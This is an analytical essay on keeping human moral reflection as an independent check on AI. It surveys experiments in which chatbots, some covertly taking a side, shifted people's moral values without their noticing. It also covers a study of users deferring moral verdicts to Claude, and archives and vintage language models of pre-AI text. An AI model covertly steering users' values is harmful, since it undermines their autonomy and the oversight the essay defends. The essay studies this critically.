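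Carlsmith doesn't conclude that humans have to do all the reflecting. He expects a superintelligent AI to know how people would extend their concepts, and thinks the main difficulty will be getting it to reason that way. He also recognises that people may extend their concepts differently, so someone would have to decide whose way the AI should follow.

Bentham's Bulldog moves towards this position when he considers the possibility that there are no moral truths. In that case, he would have AI act like a parliament in which each moral theory holds seats in proportion to the support it would have among people who had reflected ideally. The AI would then have to work out correctly what people would conclude after reflection. He thinks this would make its task easier, because people could verify what they would care about under given conditions. But verifying this directly would require observing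 people as they reflect under something like those conditions, and people whom the AI had already persuaded would be poor evidence. A handoff would therefore need human reference points even more if there are no moral truths.

### Whether sheltered reflection is redundant

Sceptics of the long reflection also argue that anyone able to protect human reflection well enough could work out its result without waiting for it. A powerful AI might keep the world stable while humanity debates its values, and someone might complain that they have less influence than others just because they hate posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects for this and every other reasonable complaint, it largely determines the outcome of the debate. If it doesn't, some undesirable influence may decide the future. An AI wise enough to tell good influences from bad ones would already understand human values well enough to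 calculate much of the answer.

The argument is strong against the hope of perfect shelter, because deciding which influences corrupt a debate already involves a judgment about values, but it is much weaker against partial shelter. A court can keep newspapers away from jurors without predicting their verdict, and the organisers of an assembly can ban chatbots from the room without a complete theory of good influence. A calculated answer would need checking too, and the most direct check would be to see what some actual people concluded.

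### Sharing reflection with AI

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people and AI should decide things together for a while. He compares this to the period in chess when a human working with a computer could beat a stronger computer playing alone. But he thinks that once AI is clearly better, a human veto would do harm, as would an amateur's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People would also tend to veto the moral corrections they most needed, since those are the ones they resist.

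The comparison is imperfect because chess games have results, so an amateur who can't follow Carlsen's reasoning can still see that he wins. Ethics has no comparable result to show whose judgment is better, so people may want to stay involved even if they suspect that the AI reasons better than they do.

Others think sharing should be the goal rather than a stage on the way to a handoff. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. They think much of the value of deliberation comes from what it does for the people who take part. Using a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, they call a tool "complementary" if the human ability it supports remains when the tool is gone, as arithmetic does after practice with an abacus, and "competitive" if the ability declines.

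They compare handing reflection to AI with sharing it for seven abilities, including self-reflection. A chatbot could guess someone's opinions from their age and other personal data, or it could ask them to put their values into words and then show them any tensions between those values. Assemblies in Japan have used Cartographer, a tool of the second kind. After hearing an expert, participants answer its questions alone, then discuss their written answers in small groups.

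Another ability is collaboration. A language model could turn a group's transcripts into a neat list of themes and present the list as what the group said. One practitioner compared the effect to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own work. The model could instead write a first draft for the group to question and revise. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, an assembly's 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language.

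The same choice comes up when people disagree. Software could soften harsh words before anyone hears them, or it could flag a strong objection that a group nearing consensus has ignored.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of these tools in this way, so they have to infer which side each one would fall on. They also point out that replacing one skill can make room for another, as calculators did for more advanced mathematics.

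Their test detects lost ability, but it wouldn't detect a bias people had picked up. People in the fish-farming country might practise with a reflective chatbot, argue better than before once it was gone, and still all begin with the question it always asked first. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, has a similar worry. He thinks any system that works through language will shape thought to some degree, and calls the worst case "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that a pleasant design leads people to mistake the software's words for their own.

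A tool can therefore be good for the participants and still make their conclusions less useful as a reference point. Chwalisz and colleagues see almost no downside to AI translation, because it takes over a chore without removing any deliberation. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that when AI tools summarise contributions in several languages, the summaries often reflect the framing of majority-language speakers. An assembly meant to serve as a check on AI would need stricter rules on AI tools than one meant mainly to teach people to deliberate.

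### AI and deliberation at scale

Weinberg, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the biggest potential gain from AI is scale. Citizens' juries allow careful discussion among a few people, while referendums and public consultations reach many but allow little discussion. He expects AI to let tens of thousands take part in structured deliberation. It could also explain technical documents in plain language, provide captions and translation, and track what governments do with people's recommendations. Fort Collins, Colorado, has already used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a contested land-use issue.

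Small groups reflecting on values can miss views that few people hold, but AI summaries can lose those views too. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put them in a vague category such as "community impact" or leave them out. In the fish-farming country, the views of the few people who first worried about fish could have disappeared from the record in the same way.

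Weinberg wants organisers to return AI summaries to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. He would also bar any summarising tool from public deliberation unless independent tests showed that it protected dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people do without AI. Somebody would have to keep summarising by hand to provide the comparison, but this need not take much work. A random sample of 500 of the 10,000 comments would contain, on average, ten of the 200 that raise the concern, enough for a careful reader to notice it and look for it in the AI's summary.

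Weinberg doesn't think public bodies are ready to run such checks. Most lack the staff to evaluate these tools, and they depend on private suppliers, who end up deciding which voices to highlight and how to frame the choices. He would fund public expertise and open-source platforms before funding more capable AI.

### Where the three views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI systems acquire good values as they become more capable. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept that AI can discover, the researcher known as davidad argues that leading models have already acquired good values. He thinks they came to grasp what it means to be good, and stopped merely mirroring human values, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Carlsmith expects understanding to come with capability but thinks the disposition to act on it may not. If davidad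 is right, there is less need to protect human reflection from AI, but people would still need a way to find out whether he is right.

Another factual question is whether people can recognise moral reasoning that is better than their own. The escalating ladder and any arrangement in which people correct an AI's advice depend on this ability. Without it, people checking an AI's reasoning will catch crude errors but miss subtle ones. How far AI steers the people who use it also matters, because if the effect is small, they lose little independence by sharing reflection with it. And if important decisions have to be made within minutes, an assembly that needs several weekends can examine only the principles behind them.

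Evidence can't fully settle whether to hand reflection to AI, because the answer may also depend on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, people might reasonably replace human reflection with a better way of finding them. If they don't, human reflection may itself be the standard. In another Forethought podcast, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophical questions or only requires well-designed institutions. If institutions are enough, reference points could be useful mainly for keeping rival views available, even if they never show which view is correct.

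People also disagree about whether it matters who decides, apart from how good the decisions are. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, though he also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI directs the use of more distant resources. Chwalisz and colleagues think people lose something when they stop deliberating, even if a machine would have given them the same recommendation. Lazar would treat a superintelligent AI like a state and require it to justify its actions in terms that the people under its power could not reasonably reject. He prefers this to a "loving machine god" that acts on one demanding idea of the good. He thinks such a god should terrify anyone who doesn't share that idea.

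## How far conversations with AI shift people's values

The case for preserving reference points is weaker if talking to AI barely changes what people care about. Recent experiments show that a chatbot can change people's moral judgments. The size and duration of the effect differed between experiments, and none followed people for more than a few weeks.

### A chatbot that took no side

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied a mild kind of influence, a chatbot that helps someone think but recommends nothing. They had 200 US adults work through three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. In one, the writer was choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner liked. In another, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away. After each dilemma, participants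 wrote advice to the person and filled in a third of a standard values questionnaire, which describes people with different priorities and has participants rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6.

Participants considered the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before giving advice on the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values or settle the question. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

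The main measure was "personal focus", the weight someone gives to achievement, power, pleasure and independence minus the weight they give to tradition, security and care for others. At the start, all four groups gave more weight to the second set of values. After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the reading group, 0.38 points more in the Claude group and 0.31 points more in the Gemini group. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another, gives effect sizes of d = 0.37 to 0.51. The largest effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 70th. Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

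By the next dilemma, a few minutes later, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of that narrowing came from the reading group, whose personal focus had risen gradually throughout the session.

The reading group also read AI text, so comparing the groups leaves out any effect that talking to AI and reading it share. The gradual rise might have come from the AI text, or simply from answering three questions in a row about self and others. A group that had no contact with AI would have helped separate these explanations. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may come from extra time spent thinking. Even a shift that lasts a few minutes can matter if someone makes a decision in that time, for example by filling in a postal vote right after consulting a chatbot.

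### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that secretly took a side. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, mostly by asking questions and bringing up considerations that favoured its side. For the other four, it made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

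When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Average ratings hardly changed after small talk. This is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' findings, because their neutral chatbot discussed the dilemma itself, while small talk about cats gives people no reason to reconsider their views on nepotism.

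The two-week result is weaker than it looks. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Averaging all the small-talk acts hides this drift, because high ratings fall while low ones rise. When Teng and colleagues looked only at small-talk acts with high ratings, these had held steady during the session but had fallen significantly two weeks later, although nobody had argued about them. The persuaded ratings did not move over those two weeks, so part of the gap had closed. The immediate effect still holds, but the lasting one is probably smaller than the headline figures.

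Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots that argued in different directions. The 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from the best overall outcome. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh outcomes. When participants answered alone again two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

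Drift towards the middle can't explain these gaps, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. Memory might explain some of them, since participants saw the same dilemmas each time and could recall the arguments or their own answers. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues found much less movement in an experiment with open debate, reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that opposed their view, and others read an opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, the readers' opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in either direction. The debaters' opinions changed by 0.87, or by 0.93 if the chatbot had personal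 information about them. Neither difference from the readers was statistically significant. AI also wrote the statements the readers saw, so this experiment has the same gap as Rahman's.

The chatbots moved more than the people did, by 1.19 points, or 1.48 with personal information. A chatbot that yields this easily is more likely to confirm its users' values than to replace them. That could also undermine reflection, because people might believe their view had withstood the strongest argument against it.

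The size of the shift may depend on how settled people's views are. Lyu's participants had about 49 exchanges each, on contrived cases they had probably never considered, while Jiang's participants debated a single familiar controversy. Many people in the fish-farming country had never wondered whether fish feel pain, so their views on that question may have been easier to change than their views on abortion or tax.

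### How often people ask AI for moral verdicts

In experiments, researchers decide what people discuss with a chatbot, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people chose to have on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those where the risks being studied hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several risks, including the potential for Claude's values to override the user's. For that risk, a conversation was rated moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they were a good person, and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment.

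Anthropic put severe cases of this kind at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate cases at 1 in 210 and mild cases at 1 in 70. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate scale, there would be about 48,000 severe and 480,000 moderate cases daily. Personal topics carried more risk, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

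In the moderate and severe cases, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and few argued when it gave a confident verdict. Claude rarely forced its opinions on them.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where someone's values had demonstrably become distorted, but they could have found one only if the user had recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They also looked at each conversation separately, so the rates could reflect many people who occasionally want a verdict or a few who want one every day. A Claude model judged whether Claude had overstepped, which is the kind of circular check that a reference point is meant to avoid. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of human ratings, but that is a generous standard on a four-step scale.

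The rating scheme may also miss subtler influence. It assigns "none" to conversations in which the AI offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values, but Rahman's participants had conversations much like these and their priorities still shifted.

### Why people may not notice

Asking users how they feel about a chatbot reveals little about whether it influenced them. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability and intelligence. Together the ratings accounted for only 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people shifted, which could easily be due to chance. In Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong study, participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but they didn't ask anyone directly whether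 the chatbot had tried to change their mind.

Jiang's participants noticed that they and the chatbot had moved closer together, but underestimated how much. Compared with the readers, the measured gap narrowed by about 44 per cent of the scale's length and the perceived gap by about 29 per cent.

Among Claude conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed regret, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, but a developer that trained its models on such feedback could end up rewarding conversations with the potential to distort.

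### When a shift is a corruption

None of these measurements shows whether anyone's values got worse. A rise of 0.4 points in personal focus might be good for someone who always gives way to their family and bad for someone who neglects a disabled sibling, but it would look the same on the questionnaire.

For Sharma and colleagues, a conversation disempowers someone if it moves them towards inauthentic value judgments, meaning ones that don't express their own values. Their example is a person who cares about a forest and, under pressure they don't notice, comes to think that economic needs should override protecting it. Taking advice or changing one's behaviour isn't a corruption in itself. This definition fits cases of later regret well, but it is harder to apply when the values themselves change. A person who used to care nothing for fish and now does has departed from their old values,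 but that change might be the best thing reflection did for them.

A more practical question may be whether the influence would have pushed people the same way regardless of the merits. Teng's chatbot chose its side based on the participant's rating, and in Lyu's experiment a random draw determined which moral theory people came to favour. Both are closer to the hypnotist in the number puzzle than to the helper, even if many of the individual arguments were sound. The question is harder with an ordinary chatbot, because nobody may have chosen the direction and the developers may not know there is one. Researchers could still give people the best replies to the arguments that moved them, tell them what is known about the chatbot's leanings, and ask for their views again after a month away from it. If people dropped the new view, that would suggest it was the product of steering, while those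 who kept it would have better grounds for calling it their own, though it could still be wrong.

### What short experiments miss

A single-session study measures how much one conversation shifts a person's values, but the long-run effect also depends on how much of that shift fades before the next conversation. If every conversation shifts a person's values by *s* points in the same direction, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total shift just after a conversation eventually levels off at *s* / *f*.

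The short experiments are compatible with almost no long-run change in values and with a great deal, because nobody has measured how shifts fade over hundreds of conversations. In an invented example, if each conversation moves people by 0.4 points and nine tenths of the accumulated shift fades before the next, the total never exceeds about 0.44 points. If each conversation moves them by only 0.01 points but just 1 per cent of the accumulated shift fades, the total approaches a full point and gets nine tenths of the way there after about 230 conversations. An experiment the size of Rahman's would probably detect the first effect and would have almost no chance of detecting the second, which ends up more than twice as large. Real people might also get bored or start to resist, which would change these totals. The WildChat conversations span a year, but the analysis of them tracks concepts,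 not values.

Experiments on individuals also miss changes that reach everyone. If AI has altered newspapers and leaflets, it has altered them for the control group too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect people's behaviour to converge most where a few companies supply most of the models, the models give similar advice, and users have little access to other expertise. An experiment that gives a few hundred people a chatbot for ten minutes can't test this, because it doesn't change the society around them.

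### The comparison group a long study would need

A study of slow change in values would need a group that goes without AI for years and resembles the people who use it. People who already avoid AI differ from users in other ways, so researchers would have to choose at random who abstains, measure everyone's values beforehand and keep track of the people who drop out. Because people influence one another, researchers would do better to assign whole schools or villages than individuals.

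Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a small version of such a study. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US $40 a week to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of them. The researchers assigned the durations at random after everyone had agreed to abstain, so the two groups were comparable. The two-week group became slightly less lonely. They also came to feel more competent and autonomous, but this difference appeared only in a survey two weeks after the abstention ended, so a shorter study would have missed it. The researchers did not measure moral values.

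Paying people at the same rate to abstain for five years would cost $10,400 each, or more than $10 million for a thousand people, and few would accept $40 a week for that long. Keeping participants would also be hard, since only 442 of the 625 answered the last survey, five weeks after the study began. Zhao and colleagues could also recruit only people willing to stop using AI, which leaves out anyone whose job or studies depend on it.

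That excluded group will probably grow every year as employers and schools increasingly expect people to use AI. People who avoid AI will also be influenced by it more through colleagues, search results and the news, and fewer of them will have grown up without it. A study that began in 2035 could stop its participants from using chatbots, but it couldn't undo the effects of ten years of conversations. Surveys of people who have hardly used AI would therefore be more useful now than later, even before anyone has the money for a full trial.

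Researchers could avoid the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI and varying which system they get, much as Lyu and colleagues did. This would show how much people's values depend on the choice of system, but it would miss any bias the systems share. In Rahman's experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction, so comparing them only with one another would have shown almost no difference.

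## Archives of pre-AI text and the models trained on them

Text that people wrote before today's chatbots existed might expose a bias that the chatbots all share. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, John Graham-Cumming, then Cloudflare's chief technology officer, started a website listing collections of such text. He named it lowbackgroundsteel.ai, after steel made before the first nuclear tests. Some of this steel came from German warships scuttled in 1919 (The Register, 2025).

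Like this steel, pre-AI text is something nobody can make more of, though people can copy it without using it up. A laboratory can measure whether a steel plate is radioactive, but there is no reliable test for whether AI wrote a page of prose. An archive therefore needs evidence of where its texts came from and when.

Most of the demand for old text comes from concerns unrelated to checking anyone's values, such as AI developers' worry about "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output start to produce nonsense. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* makes a legal case for access to human writing on these grounds.

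### What the archives hold

Graham-Cumming publicised his site only in June 2025, in a blog post called *Low-background Steel*. The site links to a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Wikipedia's editors aim for neutrality, so the copy rarely states anyone's own values, but it records which arguments the editors thought worth including. Someone in the fish-farming country could check whether the copy's article on pain in fish already described the research that chatbots later brought up.

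The site also lists wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use different words. Its maintainer stopped updating it because AI text had made the counts unreliable. Word counts contain no moral judgments, but they can help detect fake pre-AI documents. If a document dated 2015 is full of words that chatbots use unusually often, its date is worth checking.

The Internet Archive keeps saving dated copies of websites and now has more than a trillion pages, according to Lab News' *Lab Babble*. Much of that material is newer than ChatGPT, so readers who want pre-AI text have to filter it by date. They can also compare versions of the same page from before and after ChatGPT's release, such as a fish farmers' association's statement on animal welfare in 2019 and in 2026.

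Libraries hold the older material. In June 2025, Harvard began releasing nearly a million books to AI researchers, in 254 languages and dating from as early as the fifteenth century (The Christian Science Monitor, *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*, 2025). Several of the models described below depend on this release.

### Proving a text's date

Suppose a campaigner in the fish-farming country presents a scan of a pamphlet, apparently from 1975, that argues passionately for a ban. An AI system could have written the text and generated the image of yellowed paper.

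Physical copies would be good evidence that the pamphlet is real. If three libraries own it on paper, and one of them entered it in a card catalogue in 1976, a forger would have had to plant the copies and alter the catalogue. Specialists can also examine the paper and ink. The date on a title page is much weaker evidence, since anyone can have a single copy of a new book printed with the date 2019.

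Digital files need a different kind of proof, which usually starts with a checksum, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With a good method, changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. Anyone who recorded the checksum of the Wikipedia copy in 2022 can recalculate it today to see whether the file has changed.

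A checksum doesn't show when it was made, so the owner can send it to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. A library can also combine the checksums of a million files into one, timestamp that, and print it in a newspaper. This protects against unannounced deletions as well as alterations, because removing a single file changes the combined checksum.

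A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. One made in December 2026 can't show that the file existed in 2021, so proof that a text is pre-AI has to rest on records from before November 2022. Timestamping old files now is still worthwhile because it will distinguish them from later forgeries. A timestamp also can't show who wrote a text. Developers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, so a file from 2021 may contain some AI text, though probably not much.

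Keeping copies with several custodians guards against a dishonest or careless one. If five institutions hold the same files and one changes its copy, its checksums will no longer match the other four. But if all five downloaded the same altered file, their checksums will match and won't reveal the alteration. The custodians also need to renew their timestamps periodically, since mathematicians sometimes find weaknesses in old checksum methods.

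### Losses and running costs

Even a well-dated archive can disappear. In 2023 a court found that the Internet Archive had infringed copyright by making copies of books available during the Covid lockdowns, and in 2024 the archive suffered a major cyberattack. A lawsuit could force every custodian in one country to delete the same files, so it helps to have custodians in different legal systems.

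Demand from AI developers may also be reducing the supply of old printed books. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that the company ISBNdb was advertising printed books as training data free of AI text. 404 Media later reported that ISBNdb had since taken the pages down, called the offer a "test of market interest", and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of actual sales.

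Court records are better evidence. *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that internal documents in a lawsuit against Anthropic described a plan to buy and scan millions of books. Many were destroyed, because fast scanning involves cutting off the spine and feeding the loose pages into a machine. Booksellers have also noticed large, apparently random orders from buyers they can't identify, and one told 404 Media they were uneasy that uncommon books were being pulped. Some requests fail, including one that a Dutch antiquarian bookseller interviewed by Fortune (2026) took for spam, as did several of his colleagues.

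Scanning a book this way saves its words in a private file but destroys a physical copy that could have proved their age. The loss might matter for a pamphlet with four surviving copies, though it hardly matters for a bestseller with thousands.

Storing text is cheap. The training corpus of talkie, a historical language model, contains 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly one terabyte at about four characters per token. If commercial storage costs $250 per terabyte per year, a rough assumption, five copies would cost $1,250 a year. Saving the web is far more expensive. A trillion saved pages would take up 100,000 terabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes each, and one copy would cost $25 million a year at the same price. A large institution could reduce that cost by running its own disks.

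The main expense of a text archive would be the staff needed to replace failing disks, check the copies against one another, renew the timestamps and deal with lawyers. A country could probably do this well for a few salaries.

### Reading and searching

The simplest way to consult an archive is to read some of it. The fish-farming country's newspapers might have printed 40,000 letters about fishing before 2022. Two people could read a random sample of 400 in a few days, without any help from AI. If 12 of the 400 mentioned the suffering of fish, the share among all 40,000 would probably be between 2 and 5 per cent. The readers would also see the reasons people gave.

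A random sample is a poor way to find rare arguments. If only ten of the 40,000 letters made a particular point, the sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A keyword search can find such letters, but only if the writers used the expected words. A search for "animal welfare" will miss a letter from 1910 about "cruelty to dumb creatures".

AI can search by meaning and would probably find that letter. People can catch invented quotations easily by checking each passage it returns against the original scan, but they can't see what it left out. The hand-read sample can help them estimate that. If the AI finds only six of the 12 letters that people found by hand, it is probably missing about half of the relevant letters in the archive, and if the missing six all oppose a ban, the search may be biased against that view. This check takes a few days' work and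 would have to be repeated for each new kind of question.

### Talkie, a language model from 1930

Vintage language models offer a third way to consult an archive. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Users can ask it questions that no writer of the time addressed in those words.

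The main training run for talkie would cost about $35,000. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²² calculations. It also assumes chips that perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour. Failed runs, staff and text preparation would add a good deal to the cost.

Preparing the text is difficult because the software that converts images of old pages into characters makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but they found that it tends to insert modern facts into old documents, which harms a reference point much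 more than garbled words do.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which can only continue a piece of text. To turn talkie's base model into a chatbot, its makers first trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce the kind that Claude judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

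Claude helped to train the chat version of talkie, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behaviour less true to its period. After such training, an earlier, smaller version spoke in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. They hope to use vintage models as the judges in future. Until then, the chat version is a poor check on Claude. The base model doesn't have this problem, but it is harder to use.

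### Temporal leakage

Talkie also has some information from after its cutoff date. When asked who was US president in 1936, it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is temporal leakage, in which later material enters a corpus or model meant to stop at an earlier date. It happened even though talkie's makers had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. Later text can enter because some documents have the wrong date in library records and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

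Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed web addresses, publishers' details and library stamps, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone. Historians would want the stamps, which help to prove a copy's age, so an archive should store the original scans as well as the cleaned text.

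Luo and colleagues also avoided training their chatbot on modern answers. Each answer in their training examples could use only words from a particular pre-1913 passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. They still used modern AI to build the examples. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000, which people then reviewed, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep.

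Some later text still got through the filter. One version of the model dated the US Civil Rights Act to 1964 and described what it did. The researchers traced this leak to the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. They traced another, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Library records may date a whole series by its first volume, which would let decades of later volumes pass a date filter.

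Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several historical models about 1,726 events from 1700 to 2025. For events after their cutoffs, talkie gave correct details beyond those in the question 0.6 per cent of the time, and the two versions of TypewriterLM did so 0.3 and 0.6 per cent. Each percentage represents only three to seven events, too few to rank the models. A low rate can also mean that a model has learned very little. Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, leaked nothing but also got nothing right about events before its cutoff.

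Leaked values would be much harder to find than leaked facts, because a general attitude towards segregation has no specific date, unlike the Civil Rights Act. If a modern editor apologised in an introduction for a Victorian author's views on race, a model could learn the editor's attitude without learning any fact that would reveal the leak. None of the leakage tests so far would detect this.

### Two ways to question a model of the past

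*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many questions specify whose perspective the answer should take. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu's answer was that Indians themselves had taken the lead in introducing it. A wrong option, from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A model that gave a single view of the period would miss this disagreement.

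The researchers scored the models in two ways. With likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write anything. Researchers show it a question and calculate how probable it finds each of several answers, one or more of them authentic. A longer answer is always less probable, so they average over its tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first token of the answer, p₂ is its probability for the second token given the first, and so on.

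Talkie's base model did best on this test, but on questions that ask for a passage fitting a particular time and author, it gave the authentic answer the highest score only 24.9 per cent of the time. Talkie's makers also built a "modern twin" with the same design but trained it on web text, and its figure was 13.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that training on old text made the difference.

Commercial systems scored much higher when the models had to write their own answers. On the same kind of question, and on others that asked for a fictional character's dialogue, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and its GPT-6 Astra 71.4. The average authentic answer would score 90. A Claude model judged most of the models' answers, but Underwood and colleagues also had six people compare pairs of them, and the people tended to prefer answers from the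 higher-scoring models.

Commercial models are still not a better reference point, because they are the systems people want to check and they were also trained on later writing about the past. Underwood and colleagues found that they exaggerate the ways in which old writing departs from modern norms, for instance by making female characters excessively pious. Someone who asked such a model what Victorians thought about fish might get a caricature and conclude too quickly that the past had nothing to teach.

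Underwood and colleagues suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots will come from more reflective modern models rather than from models with no knowledge of the present. They may be right about chatbots, since good historians also know what happened after the period they study. But for checking modern AI, a less convincing answer from an independent source may be more useful.

Likelihood scoring is therefore the more promising method, and it could work for questions about values. Researchers could give talkie's base model the words "To leave a fish gasping on the bank is" and compare the probabilities of "cruel" and "harmless". They would have to try many wordings. They would also have to use the base model, because chat training seems to have reduced talkie's accuracy. Scored this way, its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference fell from 44 to 25 per cent after chat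 training.

The result would still show what people were likely to write, which isn't always what they believed. Someone who thinks fishing is cruel may write a letter about it, but people who see nothing wrong with fishing rarely write to say so. Underwood and colleagues propose a similar experiment with advice from a 1910 conduct book, to see how its probability varies with date, country and type of writing, but they say no model they tested is good enough to support it yet.

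Luo and colleagues also suggest using historical models to study past social values, but they haven't done it. In their closest attempt, they asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a train as a row of cars behind a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle with two horses. The model evidently mixes periods, and this would be harder to notice if it were combining moral views from 1750 and 1910 rather than descriptions of vehicles.

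### What people learn from talking to talkie

Talking to a vintage model can change how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in the US and UK talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5. They also played a game of guessing how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her.

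Before the session, both groups thought people had valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do now. In the talkie group, this gap was 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and afterward it had disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.54 points.

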